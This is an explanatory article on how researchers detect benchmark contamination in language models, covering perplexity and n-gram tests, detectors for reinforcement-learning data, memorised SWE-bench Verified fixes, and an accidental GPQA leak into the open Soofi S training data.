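Here t is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in four, and a perplexity of 1 if it gives every correct token a probability of 1. Xu and colleagues calculate perplexity only on a problem's solution, because some kinds of training ignore the question.

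The other measure is n-gram accuracy. The researchers join a question to its solution, cut the text at five points, and have the model continue from each cut. The score is the share of cuts where the model exactly reproduces the next few tokens, usually five.

A model might score well on either measure because the text is easy to predict. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each benchmark with reworded copies of itself:

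1. ChatGPT rewords the items in both the training split and the test split, keeping each problem's structure and difficulty. It does this three times.
2. The researchers measure the model on the original items and on the copies, and average the results for the three copies.
3. They calculate the relative drop for each split. In their example, a model scores 38.47% on the original training items and 21.52% on the reworded ones. The difference is 16.95 points, which is 44.06% of the original score.
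4. They subtract the test split's drop from the training split's drop.

The subtraction corrects for any difference in predictability between ChatGPT's wording and the original, which should affect both splits about equally. If the drop is still much larger on the training split, the model predicts the exact wording of those items unusually well and has probably trained on them. A clearly negative result suggests that it trained on the test split instead.

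Xu and colleagues checked the method by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 benchmark items and comparing them with 1,000 items it hadn't seen. The difference between the two sets was close to zero before training and clearly positive afterwards.

"Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models" tested 31 models and found signs that about half had been trained on the GSM8K or MATH training splits. On GSM8K, the difference in n-gram accuracy drops was 35.54 points for Qwen-7B and 0.96 for Mistral 7B. The Aquila2 models also had large differences. Their developers had already acknowledged training on GSM8K by accident, which is a good reason to trust the method.

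The most striking result came from Qwen-1.8B, a very small model, which completed all five n-grams correctly in 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 MATH test examples. Xu and colleagues don't call this cheating, since their measures can't show whether a developer included the data on purpose.

### A model that has seen both splits

The method has a serious blind spot, which these invented figures illustrate.

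| What the model trained on | Drop on training split | Drop on test split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither split | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Training split only | 44% | 10% | 34 points |
| Both splits | 44% | 44% | 0 points |

A developer that trained on the test items gets the same final result as one that used nothing from the benchmark. Looking at the two drops separately gives some evidence, since 44% looks suspicious beside 4%. But no fixed threshold separates contaminated models from uncontaminated ones, because the size of a drop also depends on the model's size and ability.

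Outsiders can sometimes detect training on a benchmark by looking for items that a model recites, as Xu and colleagues did with Qwen-1.8B. This works only if the training data kept the original wording and layout. Aquila2-34B's developers had accidentally trained it on the whole GSM8K test set, yet exact matching largely missed this. The model wrote "The answer is" where GSM8K marks the final answer with a row of hash signs, probably because the developers had reformatted the data.

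So the method is best at finding developers that trained on the public training split but not on the test items, a practice people disagree about. It can miss training on the test items themselves, which nobody defends.

### Closed models and false alarms

Outsiders often can't calculate perplexity for closed models, because the companies don't provide token probabilities. They can still ask a model to complete a text. But Andy Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed developers' reporting of train-test overlap, point out that a developer could fine-tune its model not to reveal training data. They recommend using such tests to check developers' reports, but don't think the tests can replace those reports.

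Detecting training data from a model's answers is sometimes no better than guessing. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for Llama 3.1 70B, a detector flagged 44.6% of the Wikipedia passages that counted as training data and 44.6% of those that didn't. For scientific papers, the figures were 54.1% and 42.7%, respectively.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured the errors of a popular completion test, in which a model gets the first part of a problem and has to supply the rest word for word. Seven open models took the test on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. They still completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems, which none of them can have seen in training.

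The models could complete these problems exactly without remembering anything, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n," and sometimes that was all the model had to supply. Anand found no exact completions when the prompt included 60% of the problem or less, so testers can avoid most false alarms of this kind by using shorter prompts.

Missed cases are harder to avoid. In an earlier experiment that Anand cites, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Anand tested a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model, and it completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned version may have lost the ability to recite the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them. Anand hasn't proved this, but recommends treating a negative result as only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen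 the problems.

Rewording benchmark data also makes it harder to detect in training, because a model trained on a paraphrase won't necessarily reproduce the original. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls this "evasive" contamination and proposes a detector that needs only the model's answers.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves fewer traces

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning make the training text more probable under the model, so perplexity can later reveal that the model was trained on it. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model's own successful solutions more probable, and never rewards it for reproducing the benchmark's wording or official solution.

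*From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers included 64 mathematics problems among the 640 used in a model's reinforcement learning and kept another 64 out. Before training, the model's accuracy on the two groups differed by 0.9 percentage points. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% of the problems it had trained on and 8.8% of the others, though this 8.2-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1 to 16 points. Tests based on probabilities still gave little signal of which problems had been used in training.

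Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a different approach, called Self-Critique, in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. They ask the model to solve a problem, then show it its solution and ask for a different one. They measure how uncertain the model is about each token as it writes both solutions. If the pattern of uncertainty hardly changes between the two, the model may be stuck on a method it learned by training on that problem.

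Hongbo Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, use only the model's written answers. They have the model solve each problem 32 times and count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. They find each solution's closest match, then average the ten smallest distances to get a measure they call Min-kNN Distance. Solutions tend to be more alike for problems the model has practised.

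Both groups report AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen practised problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unpractised one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect detector gets 1.00.

| Detector | Models tested | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique, tested by Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 |
| Self-Critique, tested by Tao and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.64 |
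| Self-Critique, tested by Hongbo Zhang and colleagues | Eight models | 0.51 |
| Perplexity, tested by Hongbo Zhang and colleagues | The same eight | 0.60 |
| Min-kNN Distance, tested by Hongbo Zhang and colleagues | The same eight | 0.70 |

Self-Critique did hardly better than guessing when another team tested it on a wider range of models. Min-kNN Distance may also do worse when other teams test it, since the table includes only its inventors' results. For four of the eight models, Hongbo Zhang and colleagues compared the training problems with problems from other sources, such as AIME, so the detector may have partly picked up on differences in difficulty or style. For the other four models, where the problems were more closely matched, its average AUC was 0.68 and its lowest was 0.57.

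*LaRA* (2026) looks for signs of reinforcement learning in a model's layers, which could help, but outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the weights. Detection also depends on the order of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some detectors reached average AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.89 on models fine-tuned on benchmark questions, but did worse after the models went through reinforcement learning.

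### What a weak detector could still show

An AUC of 0.70 is too low to support an accusation about a single puzzle. Suppose the detector's scores for practised and unpractised puzzles follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags only 5% of the unpractised puzzles would then catch about 18% of the practised ones.

Checking a whole training split is much easier, because a small average difference becomes clear over hundreds of puzzles. OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 300 of ARC's 400 public training tasks. If OpenAI had chosen those tasks at random and named the 100 it left out, outsiders could have used the 100 as a comparison set. With an AUC of 0.70 and the same bell curves, the average scores of the two groups would differ by more than six standard errors, far too much to be chance.

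Nobody has shown that these detectors work that well on coloured grids or on a model as strong as o3. OpenAI never released the December version, so outsiders couldn't have run the test. But outsiders have a real chance of checking a company's account if it names the tasks it used and offers the same model to the public.

Training on lookalike tasks is harder to detect. These detectors all test whether a particular item was in the training data. A hidden ARC puzzle would not be, even if the developer trained the model on a million imitations of the public ones. A detector that also reacts to similar items could flag such a model, but its users couldn't tell whether the cause was imitations or a leak. Min-kNN Distance scored 0.71 on reworded training problems, almost the same as the 0.72 it scored on the originals. That is useful for catching paraphrases, but it suggests that the detector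 can't distinguish a copy from a close variant.

Luck sometimes provides better evidence, as when Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names, but even that didn't show how Google had trained the model.

### The memorised bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Two discoveries in 2026 concerned test items, and training on those is more serious than training on a training split. OpenAI made the first while examining SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that engineers had checked for fairness. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed to fix the remaining bugs.

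OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

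These flaws helped reveal contamination, because a model that solves a nearly impossible task may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. To pass its tests, a solution needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. Andy Zhang and colleagues mention that the research organisation Transluce similarly found Claude 3.5 solving broken security tasks with memorised answers.

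OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and could vary its questions over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models had memorised some of the material. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and the corrected code when given only the task's identification number. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 supplied the exact fix for a task after seeing a fragment of its description.

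This is strong evidence of exposure, and OpenAI obtained it for two competitors' models without seeing their training data. OpenAI published examples but no totals, so the evidence doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. It also doesn't show targeting, because the bugs and their fixes come from public software projects and a model could have learned them there. OpenAI ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 was simply giving the models the answers.

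OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The reworded GPQA questions in an open dataset

Readers made the other discovery without a detector. In July 2026 a publicly funded German consortium released a report on Soofi S, a language model for German and English, and published much of the model's training data. Readers who looked through one of the datasets, QA-base, found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, including some from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which developers most often report scores.

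The developers confirmed the finding and explained it in a corrected report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that QA-base was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training splits of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training split, but its makers published all the questions as a single file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The team's program selected splits by name, so it treated the test questions as training data.

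The same mistake had also let TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks into the training data. The team hadn't reported scores on those benchmarks, but disclosed the problem so that nobody else would be misled by testing Soofi S on them.

Droste and colleagues had tracked the model's GPQA Diamond score throughout this stage of training and noticed nothing odd. It rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose by 18.3 points. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage, and its effect, whatever its size, looked like ordinary progress. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of detecting contamination that the developers missed with access to every checkpoint.

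The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and published a corrected dataset. It also stopped selecting data by name and now uses a list of approved splits for each benchmark, which fixes the cause. A second safeguard, a search for matching strings of words, is weaker because reworded questions can easily get past it. The team didn't retrain Soofi S as part of these corrections, so the model has still learned from the GPQA questions.

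Anyone can make this kind of check when the training data is public. Anand searched the published training data of OLMo 2 for 15-word passages from the middle of MATH-500 problems and found them for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Some of those matches may be coincidences, but a 25-word passage is very unlikely to match by chance, and Anand found those for 77 of 219 problems. OpenAI could not get a count like this by questioning Claude and Gemini.

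Publishing training data doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. The Soofi team had all the data before its first report and still missed the problem. The team also lost a benchmark result because it was open about its data. A company that made the same mistake with secret data would probably have kept its score.

The corrected QA-base still contains paraphrases of other benchmarks' training splits, because the team had meant to include them. One can ask whether they make Soofi S's scores on those benchmarks less meaningful, as people asked about o3 and its 300 ARC puzzles. Anyone can open QA-base and count the examples, but only OpenAI can say which puzzles it used.
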